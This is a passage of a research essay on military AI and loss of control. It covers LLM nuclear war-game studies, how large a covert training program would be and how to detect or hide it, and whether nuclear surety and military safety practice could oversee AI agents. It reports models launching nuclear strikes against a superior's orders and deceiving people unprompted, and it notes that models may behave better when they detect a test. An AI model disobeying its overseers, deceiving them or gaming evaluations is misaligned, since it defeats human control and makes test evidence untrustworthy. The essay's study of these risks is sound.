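The Genesis Mission is not a declared AGI project, and a model that predicts the properties of alloys would not meet the conditions for a catastrophic loss of control. Its research agents come closer because they could work through long tasks with access to large computers. The mission is also connected to the military through the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and through Hegseth's strategy, which directs the Pentagon to support and use the platform. A future government could turn the same computers and staff toward a national AGI project, but that would be a new decision, and no public evidence shows that anyone has made it.

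### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a King's College London preprint by Kenneth Payne, reports a test of how general models behave when they make military decisions. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced its intentions and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to surrender.

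Earlier experiments produced less extreme results. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models as national decision-makers and found that all of them escalated, but Fujimoto and Benz explain that violent or nuclear escalation was rare. Payne put his models into nuclear crises, whereas the earlier simulations also included peaceful matters such as trade agreements, so the difference in results does not show that newer models are more prone to escalate.

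*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu et al., 2025) examined disobedience in 14,400 simulations with twelve models acting as autonomous agents under pressure to take catastrophic action. Some models launched nuclear strikes against a superior's orders, and some deceived people without being told to. Better reasoning did not prevent this behavior.

These experiments are mainly evidence about escalation. The researchers gave the models a role in which they could use weapons, and the harm came from bad decisions within that role. A government could prevent that harm by leaving the decisions to people, as China and the United States have agreed to do for nuclear weapons. Leaders might still follow a model's bad advice, however. The models did not have to break into a network, hide for weeks or survive an attempt to shut them down, as they would have to in a takeover.

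The strikes launched against orders are more relevant to loss of control, because they show that a model may disregard a superior's command. But the simulation had already given the model the power to launch, and models may behave differently when they can tell that a scenario is fictional. A test of takeover risk would have to start with an agent that lacked such power and measure whether the agent could gain it.

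## How large and how visible a secret frontier program would be

There are no public reports of a state training its own frontier model for defense, but that is reassuring only if such a program would be hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, buildings with heavy cooling equipment and a constant supply of electricity, all of which other states can look for.

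### What a state might keep secret

A government can hide a program's existence, as the United States does with some special access programs, or it can acknowledge the program but keep the work secret. It can also take a model that the public already uses and hide its own use of that model.

Secret use of a public model is the most plausible of these because it already happens, as press reports of Claude's role in strikes on Iran showed. Such use requires no training run, so outsiders have little to look for.

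If a state trained its own frontier model, it would more likely be able to hide the work than the program's existence. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests that a national project could keep its model in fortress-like data centers designed after SCIFs, the sealed facilities where US defense organizations handle highly classified material. Thick walls would stop eavesdroppers, but the site would still need chillers and a power supply, which are harder to hide. How hard it would be to hide the whole program depends on its size.

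### The size of a hidden training run

The number of chips a training run needs is

N = C / (r × t)

where C is the total number of operations, r is the useful operations per second from each chip, and t is the length of the run in seconds. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. That is about a fifth of the theoretical peak that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, gives for 8-bit arithmetic in its *Methodology*. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations.

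A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, therefore takes about 29,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kW per chip, including servers, networking and cooling, the site draws about 40 MW. A run of 5 × 10^26 takes about 145,000 chips and 200 MW. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of an AI data center at $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so the two sites would cost about $1.2 billion and $6 billion.

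These figures assume that the chips work without interruption and do nothing else, but a real program would also need chips for experiments and for running the finished model. The H100 is still a fair reference point because the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found in December 2025 that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of the H100's generation.

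Newer chips do more computation for the same electricity. Analysts measure mixed hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its peak performance. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry, the data center has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, not counting cooling, and should have 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW. The table uses the 0.44 kW figure, adds 20 percent for cooling and other overheads, and shows two other ways to shrink a site.

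| Assumption | Run of 10^26 operations | Run of 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100s for 100 days | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 145,000 chips, 200 MW |
| H100s for 300 days | 9,600 chips, 14 MW | 48,000 chips, 68 MW |
| Better algorithms reach the same ability with half the operations | 14,500 chips, 20 MW | 72,000 chips, 101 MW |
| Hardware as efficient as Omaha's in 2028 | 29,000 H100-equivalents, 15 MW | 145,000 H100-equivalents, 76 MW |

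Even the larger run is small by current commercial standards. Epoch AI's *Data centers* page lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest site, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1.019 million. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 could complete the 10^26 run in about two days and the larger one in ten.

A hidden program of this size would not stay at the frontier for long. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Over 100 days, that many chips would perform almost 9 × 10^27 operations, 86 times California's threshold. With current methods, a state would struggle to build a program small enough to hide but large enough to compete with the leading companies. A hidden program could still produce a dangerous model without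 matching those companies, and better algorithms will keep increasing what a given number of chips can do.

### Signs that others could look for

Chips are the easiest part of a program to trace because so few companies make them. TSMC alone makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to a United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary use, but a million chips is almost seven times as many as the 145,000-chip run would need.

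Smugglers can move large numbers of chips without leaving a clear record. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is more than four times what the larger run needs. Investigators find some of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that tracks illicit networks, used contracts to identify purchases of restricted Nvidia chips by institutions, most of which have ties to China's government and defense industry. It also identified 50 diverted shipments worth only $13.4 million in total.

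China could also use its own chips. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. If one B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, the smaller run would use 7 to 19 percent of that year's output. It would be hard to divert that many chips without civilian customers noticing. The United States would face neither problem, because it could buy chips legally and classify the order. The main outside witnesses would then be the seller's staff.

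Large AI data centers are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI identifies them by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, then estimates their computing power from the size and number of the cooling units. Observers also have time to spot a site while it is being built. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation.

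A state could choose a less conspicuous design. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Electricity records are ambiguous too, because cryptocurrency mines also draw constant power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 such mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A 40 MW military site could look like one of them in a utility's records.

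A secret program's staffing may reveal it even if its buildings do not, because it would have to recruit from a small pool of AI researchers, and rivals might notice if several left their jobs or stopped publishing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and hacking as ways to learn how capable a secret project's AI is. Learning how capable the AI is is harder than learning that the project exists. For example, The Washington Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek's progress caught many American national security officials off guard, even though its existence was no secret.

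### How likely detection is

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025) listed how much risk secret AI projects pose, and how governments could detect them, as open research questions. Researchers have since produced some estimates, but most address what size of site is detectable, not how long a search would take.

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed how well each detection method works as a site shrinks from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 100. Satellites reliably find undisguised sites above about 10 MW. At that size, cooling towers stand out, because only 3 percent of smaller US commercial buildings have one. The main evidence is an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that they rely on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be better at detecting sites than public researchers.

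Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. That range includes the 29,000-chip run but not the 145,000-chip run. Satellite images show a site's cooling equipment, and newer chips make concealment easier because they need less cooling for the same computing power. With hardware as efficient as Omaha's in 2028, a 10 MW site would hold about 19,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^26 run in roughly five months.

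The AI Futures Project estimated how much computing power China could divert before an agreement with the United States took effect. As quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, it found that a competent effort that started a year ahead could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 has. The median is so high because the scenario assumes a much larger world supply, which must be at least 107 million if 1.5 million is at most 1.4 percent of it. The median doesn't account for the chance that the United States would later discover the project. The AI Futures Project stresses that its team members had different intuitions on these questions.

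Nuclear inspectors aim for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). None of the AI estimates supports a comparable figure for detecting a hidden data center.

Detection is much faster when inspectors already know the site and can meter its electricity. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used a statistical test that inspectors can check at any moment without increasing false alarms. The test caught most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 percent more computing power to train an equally good model. With that overhead, the 29,000-chip run would need about 56,000 chips or take 193 days.

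A state could instead hide a small amount of training among legitimate work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that the site's metered energy use must then stay low enough for the declared work to explain it, and that the secret work must fit into the machine time the declared work leaves free. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors at a 200 MW site could not account for 5 percent of its energy. That 10 MW could power about 7,000 H100s, which would take more than a year to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run.

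Spreading a training run across many small sites would avoid detection by satellites and meters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that an illicit 10^26 run spread out this way, under strict limits on unmonitored chips, would cost several billion dollars, compared with about $1.2 billion at a single site. Financial and procurement records could reveal spending on that scale, and inspectors who found one site might uncover the rest.

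### Hiding behind a commercial company

All of these methods depend on finding something new, but a state may not have to build anything. A military could rent 29,000 H100-equivalents in a commercial data center the size of Colossus 2 and use only 2 percent of its capacity. Satellite images would show an ordinary commercial site. Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who uses a data center, even after a thorough analysis, because rental deals are often secret. For example, it lists Google DeepMind as the presumed user of the Omaha site but labels that identification "speculative".

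Some people at the provider would know about the arrangement, but secrecy rules might prevent them from disclosing it. The state AI laws would probably not apply to the provider either, because they regulate whoever trains the model, which here would be a federal agency.

Taking over a company's finished model would be easier still. The weights of a large model fit in a few terabytes, so someone with full access could copy them easily. The state would need chips to run the model but would not have to train it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic suggests that officials have at least considered forcing a company to cooperate. In *China's Mythos Moment*, ChinaTalk imagines how Beijing might respond to a breakthrough by a Chinese company, for example by restricting the model to laboratories and ministries.

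This is a strong objection to treating visible data centers as a safeguard. It gives less support to the claim that a program could go entirely unnoticed, because rivals would know that the company existed and roughly what its models could do. They would not know how the state had changed the model or what access it had, which are also the facts a safety investigator would need.

### Agreements between states and military sites

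Several groups have proposed international limits on AI training, enforced by inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track chips and verify their use. The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A run of that size would need only about 290 H100 chips for 100 days, far too few for satellites to find. The draft therefore requires monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s, and requires states to bring their chips into monitored facilities.

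An exemption for military sites would defeat such an agreement, since a single exempt site with 29,000 chips could exceed the limit a hundredfold. Even a small gap in coverage would matter. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the AI Futures Project's Plan A, write that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centers that states could declare. But one percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, more than the 5 × 10^26 run requires. Rodriguez and Cox argue that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones. That matters for a race, but a project that is behind can still lose control of its AI.

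Proposals differ in how much access to military sites they would need. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* recommends placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier laboratories, where they could read work logs and internal messages. Commenters objected that classified sites would be closed to inspectors and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. One reply was that refusing access would itself justify retaliation. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that each side would have to trust the other's inspectors not to spy.

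*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to monitor national AI regulation. States without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. But the United States designs most of those chips, so this threat would do little to make it open its military sites to inspection. The IAEA has the same weakness, because it does not inspect the weapons programs of the five recognized nuclear powers.

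Electricity meters would be less intrusive because they need not reveal what a model is for. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* also suggests chips that use cryptography to prove how they were used without disclosing the training process. Neither method would work at an undeclared site, so verification would also need the chip records and human sources that intelligence agencies already use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes 28 mechanisms, with separate ones for covert projects and for declared organizations.

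According to War on the Rocks, after negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive inspections. A first AI agreement could easily make a similar exception for classified data centers, limiting civilian training while leaving military programs outside both domestic regulation and international inspection.

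## Nuclear surety and military safety culture as a substitute for civilian oversight

No American nuclear weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion, although bombers carrying them have crashed and crews have dropped them by mistake. The agencies that designed and kept the weapons also wrote the safety rules, and no outside regulator licensed the weapons. Defenders of military self-regulation can cite this record as evidence that armed forces know how to manage a catastrophic technology and do not need civilians to supervise their AI. The argument holds only if the record is due more to good practice than to luck, and if military AI programs can and do follow the same practice.

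### What nuclear surety requires

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. Specialists call this the "always/never" rule. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, uses "surety" to mean the combined safety, security and control measures that serve this rule.

The two halves of the rule conflict, because every added lock is another part that could fail in wartime. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts how engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed an extra safety switch for missile warheads in the late 1950s. The Army objected that it would make the warheads less reliable.

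The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards. The armed forces must have measures to prevent:

- a nuclear yield from a weapon that is in an accident or that a crew jettisons,
- deliberate arming, launch or release without proper orders,
- inadvertent arming, launch or release, in normal conditions and in credible accidents,
- unauthorized physical or digital access that could lead to the loss or unauthorized use of a weapon.

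The digital threats are new, but the previous standards had not changed substantively since 1960, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. The program defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, so it does not promise absolute safety.

Some of the measures control people. Under the two-person rule, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The military screens these people beforehand and keeps evaluating them. No one with access to information about how to bypass a weapon's protections may serve on a two-person team that could reach a weapon.

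Locks called permissive action links keep some nuclear weapons from arming until someone enters the right code. Missile and submarine crews also need a code from outside the crew before they can launch.

The Department of Energy, which designs and builds nuclear weapons, shares responsibility for them with the Department of Defense, which keeps most of them. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires two independent safeguards against every credible sequence of events that could lead to an unintended detonation during the department's work on the weapons. Work without a second safeguard can proceed only if other means make it adequately safe and an under secretary approves. Engineers must eliminate hazards where they can, control the rest through physical design, and use procedures only where physical design cannot control them.

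### How strong links and weak links work

Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, which crews inserted shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the core inside the weapon, so safety then depended on switches. Many switches ran on 28-volt power from the aircraft, and in a crash a loose wire could supply the same voltage. Sandia's engineers later set up a "burned board room" to show visiting officials how fire could melt circuit boards and create unintended connections.

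Nuclear weapon designers put the parts that trigger a detonation behind a barrier that blocks stray electricity. The arming signal can pass through the barrier only by way of switches called strong links. A strong link operates only when it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses, which lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. A wrong pattern locks it in the safe position. Modern weapons have two strong links. One needs a pattern that a person must enter because the weapon does not store it, and the other needs evidence that the weapon is following its expected flight path.

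A long enough fire could destroy both the barrier and the strong links. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate but that fails at a lower temperature, so the fire disables the weapon before it destroys the other protections. The weak link is passive and works without power, software or anyone noticing the fire.

### Why testing cannot prove the required safety

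In 1968 Carl Walske, a senior defense official, set numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation. The Department of Energy's 2026 order keeps essentially the same limits for new and refurbished weapons:

- In normal conditions, the probability must not exceed 1 in 10^9 over a weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident or other abnormal environment, it must not exceed 1 in 10^6 per event.
- If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed 1 in 10^6.

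Walske's wording settled a disagreement among agencies over whether a probability applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, whether it covered a year or a weapon's lifetime, and whether it included the chance of the accident itself.

Tests alone cannot show that a weapon meets these limits. Suppose engineers run n independent tests of a weapon that fails with probability p, and see no failures. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

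(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1 percent. A bound of 1 in 10^6 requires three million tests without a failure, and a bound of 1 in 10^9 requires three billion weapon lifetimes without one. At one simulated crash a minute, the three million tests would take 5.7 years. If one test failed, the engineers would need about 4.7 million tests in total to support the 1 in 10^6 bound.

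Real accidents are far too few to show that the risk of a nuclear explosion in an accident is very low. The Department of Defense has acknowledged 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. If all of them counted as fair tests, the absence of a nuclear explosion would show only that the risk per accident was below about 9 percent. The record supports only a higher limit than that, because many early bombs did not have their cores inserted.

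The laboratories instead combine physical tests and computer models of the parts with an argument about how the parts work together. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 accidents would both fail once in 10^6, and a third would reduce the risk to 1 in 10^9. About 3,000 clean tests would support each figure of 1 in 1,000. The general formula is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

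If a fire that defeats the first safeguard also defeats the second one time in 100, the combined risk is 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit. Weaver notes that safeguards become harder to keep independent as a design grows more complex. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Perfect Record* cautions that any estimate for an event that has never happened is partly subjective and may underweight human error. The surety figures are therefore well-supported engineering judgments rather than measured accident rates.

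### What an AI model lacks

Engineers can choose the temperature at which a nuclear weapon's weak link melts, but they do not know how to build a comparable part into an AI model. Training spreads a model's behavior across billions of parameters, and nobody can yet identify a component that would reliably fail before the model deceived its operators.

Reliability is hard to measure even in ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli found that statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing. They also questioned whether separately written programs fail independently, which engineers must assume if they multiply the programs' failure rates. An AI agent and the AI that monitors it could also share a blind spot, especially if their developers trained them on similar data.

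Testers can copy an AI model, which gives it one advantage over a warhead. About 4,200 copies could complete three million one-hour tests in 30 days. But the tests must also be independent and resemble real use. If testers made 100 variants of each of 30,000 tasks, and the variants of a task always succeeded or failed together, three million clean results would count as only 30,000 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 10,000.

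Testers also cannot assume that variants behave alike. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning altered a Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Zhao adds that a change to the model or its surrounding software can invalidate earlier evidence. Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models would make such changes frequent.

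If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even millions of tests without a failure would provide little evidence of how it behaves in actual use. Nuclear weapons do not present this problem because they cannot detect tests.

Counting the flaws that testers have fixed does not solve this problem. Zhao describes a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that caused a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

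Defenders of military AI can reasonably answer that the surrounding system can be made safe without proving that the model is safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An unreliable model can do little damage if it runs on an isolated computer, holds no passwords and depends on a power supply that people can physically cut. These safeguards are similar to the barrier inside a nuclear weapon. They suit an agent that plans supply routes much better than one that has to break into other networks.

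### Which surety practices could apply to AI

| Surety practice | Possible use with an AI agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Two trained people approve any new access for the agent | They cannot check thousands of actions a minute |
| Coded locks | People hold credentials that the agent never sees | An agent with hacking tools might steal or bypass them |
| Barrier and strong links | The agent runs on isolated hardware | Many missions need network access |
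| Weak link | Power cuts off automatically if monitoring fails | The cut does not stop copies on other machines |
| Certification before use | Nobody fields a model or update without approval | Models may change every few weeks |
| Independent review | Staff outside the program examine the evidence | They need clearances, expertise and access to the model |

The organizational practices transfer best to AI because they do not depend on the physics of a bomb. A military could separate the people who build an agent from those who certify it, bar anyone who knows how to disable its monitoring from operating it alone, and give reviewers the right to stop the agent. Nuclear units are already inspected, and any failing grade must reach a senior Pentagon official within 24 hours.

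AI programs separate testing decisions from schedule pressure less than the nuclear surety system does, because the under secretary who tracks how quickly the programs progress also sets up the board that can waive their testing requirements. An equivalent of the surety system would give the power to grant waivers to someone with no stake in the schedule.

These practices would still offer less protection for AI than they do for nuclear weapons. A warhead's strong links remain in place when a procedure fails, but an AI agent with broad network access might have no other safeguard.

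### What past accidents say about military safety

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One came down on its parachute, as it would have in an attack. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms, and a single switch kept the firing signal from the explosives. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later called it "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He noted that shorted wires or human error had left the same kind of switch in the wrong position on other flights.

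The last safeguard held, but three others had failed together, so the safeguards were much less independent than multiplying their failure rates would assume. The correction came from inside the weapons program, which supports the military's case, but it was slow. Only half the stockpile had the new design in 1990, more than two decades after Sandia's engineers recommended it. Weaver attributes the delay partly to cost and to reluctance in both the military and the laboratories.

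On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day. The weapons' physical safeguards were intact, but people had stopped following procedures despite the military's decades of experience and detailed rules. Several crews were supposed to check the warheads, and each skipped the check or did it incompletely. Nobody knew the weapons were missing for about 36 hours. The public learned of the error from a leak to Military Times.

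The Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, is better evidence that a military can regulate itself. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. It sets strict rules for the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface. Contractors must document that each critical part meets its specification. Engineers and safety staff who do not answer to the program manager can refuse to certify the vessel.

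Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has lost only one since SUBSAFE began, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not fully SUBSAFE-certified. The program shows that internal review can work very well when reviewers have real authority and know what to measure.

SUBSAFE also has limits as a model for AI. It depends on honest evidence from suppliers, and a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma falsified test results for more than 240 batches of submarine steel over three decades before anyone found out. SUBSAFE engineers know which pipes and welds can sink a submarine, while AI researchers have no comparable list of the faults that could let an agent evade control. The Navy also created the program only after a disaster, and an irreversible AI failure would leave no chance to add safeguards afterward.

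The Patriot air-defense system, which can identify and engage targets automatically, is the closest parallel to AI. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the system operated too automatically and that its operators had learned to trust its software.

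People were in charge of the battery that shot down the Tornado, but they had about a minute to decide and little information beyond the machine's output. Requiring their approval did not give them an independent way to find out that the machine was wrong. The shootdowns were targeting errors, not loss of control, but operators of an AI agent could be in the same position.

### Skill or luck

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), political scientist Scott Sagan examined whether organizations can run dangerous technology without accidents. He drew on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are eventually inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. Sagan added that organizations have reasons to hide mistakes and that extra safeguards can cause accidents.

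One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing a fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin as an order to launch, and pilots there prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors until an officer stopped them.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, had reached more hopeful conclusions. They studied "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. They attributed this record to backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and junior staff who can stop an operation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this research to AI and notes that good organizational practice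 can sometimes keep a system safe even when its technical components are unreliable.

La Porte and Rochlin replied to their critics that they had described how some organizations perform unusually well and had not claimed that accidents were impossible. Critics of Perrow also object that his theory is hard to disprove, since its supporters can count every accident as confirmation and attribute every safe decade to luck. Sagan responds by looking at near misses. If the outcome of a close call depended on which switch happened to work, as at Goldsboro, a clean record makes the system look safer than it was.

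Sagan has the stronger argument about early nuclear weapons, because documents released later show more danger than officials admitted at the time. The Berkeley researchers have a good case for aircraft carriers, where crews repeat the same operations thousands of times and see their mistakes immediately. Operators of a military AI agent would get much less of that practice, because its software could change within weeks and its most serious failures might be rare or hidden.

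### Whether AI projects receive this scrutiny

The surety program applies to nuclear weapon systems. If the military made an AI model part of such a system, it would have to certify the software before using it in nuclear operations. An AI agent that manages an ordinary classified network, or attacks a foreign one, falls outside these rules. Its safety depends more on the military's general testing policies.

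GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared military weapons testing policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development, using detailed digital models, and collecting user feedback throughout. Policies for the programs that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. Policies for software and urgent purchases included more of them, so some AI projects may have better testing rules than new aircraft programs.

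GAO was mainly trying to help weapons reach troops faster, so its findings do not show that the tests are too lenient. But testers who join a program late may struggle to get the information they need. The Military.com article *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports that Air Force officials on the T-7A training jet had trouble getting data in time. An AI supplier that keeps its training methods secret could cause the same problem.

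The military has meanwhile reduced its capacity for independent testing. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge new weapons independently of the services buying them. In May 2025, Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and told it to drop redundant functions and any that the law did not require. If those 46 people also reviewed the department's 378 reported AI projects, each would have about eight, on top of the office's work on conventional weapons.

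The services still run their own tests, and removing duplicated work does not necessarily make weapons less safe. But a service that wants a system quickly has a conflict of interest when it evaluates that system. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered further cuts to test oversight as part of a plan to field weapons faster. GAO had already finished its draft and did not assess the effects. SUBSAFE's good record depended on reviewers who could resist schedule pressure, and these changes leave fewer of them.

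### AI in nuclear command

Under Department of Defense policy, only the president can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out that decision. The strong link that requires a person to enter a signal partly enforces this commitment physically, because an AI could not arm such a weapon without getting the signal from somewhere else.

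People could still base the decision on an AI's mistake. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the department plans to integrate nuclear command into Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a program to connect its forces and use AI to sort information faster. A president with only minutes to respond to a reported attack would depend heavily on how that information reached the White House.

On 3 June 1980, American warning displays showed large and changing numbers of incoming Soviet missiles because a computer chip had failed. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no attack. They could catch the error because the sensor data reached them without passing through the faulty equipment. If an AI system combined all the sensor data into one assessment, officers would need a separate way to see the original readings and enough time to check them.

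## Earlier state programs exempt from civilian safety rules

The factories that made America's nuclear weapons contaminated soil and water across the country, and for decades no civilian regulator had authority over them. The Soviet biological weapons program, which released anthrax over a city, also had no outside oversight. The reactors that power US Navy ships are exempt from such oversight too, but they have a strong safety record. These three programs help test whether exemption alone leaves dangers uncorrected.

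### How the weapons plants regulated themselves

The US Army began building the nuclear weapons complex in 1942 and answered to no outside agency on safety. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over in 1947 and was responsible for both producing weapons and making production safe. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran the plants under contract. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history (Offenhauer 2009), describes this arrangement as self-regulation.

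As early as 1948, a panel of the commission's own advisers warned it about its main problem, waste disposal. The panel said that the commission's methods, "if continued for decades", would present "the gravest of problems". The commission was free to ignore this advice. By 1989 the complex was storing millions of gallons of highly radioactive liquid waste in tanks.

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear power plants if they got a license from the Atomic Energy Commission. It did not require licenses for weapons plants. Licensing let the public demand hearings, comment on proposed rules and challenge decisions in court, which pushed the commission to write clearer standards. At weapons plants, officials wrote safety orders into contracts, but contractors tended to treat them as long-term goals, and the commission could not easily punish companies it relied on for warheads.

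The difference grew in 1974, when Congress gave civilian nuclear safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC also inherited the main committee of reactor-safety experts, which had reviewed some weapons reactors but now worked almost entirely on civilian ones. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, the NRC stationed inspectors at every licensed site and demanded better training. The Department of Energy, which by then ran the weapons plants, had no department-wide program for applying the accident's lessons, according to a 1981 internal review led by John Crawford. Weapons production then increased, and the plants put off maintenance.

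Of the three cases, this one offers the best evidence that exemption itself matters, because the same agency and many of the same experts initially oversaw both weapons plants and civilian power stations. The comparison is imperfect because the plants and power stations did different work, and licensing did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.

### How the contamination became known

People outside the program uncovered much of the damage. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium parts for warheads. After a fire there in 1969, scientists led by the radiochemist Edward Martell tested soil beyond the plant's boundary and found plutonium. Much of it came from drums of contaminated oil that had leaked outdoors for years.

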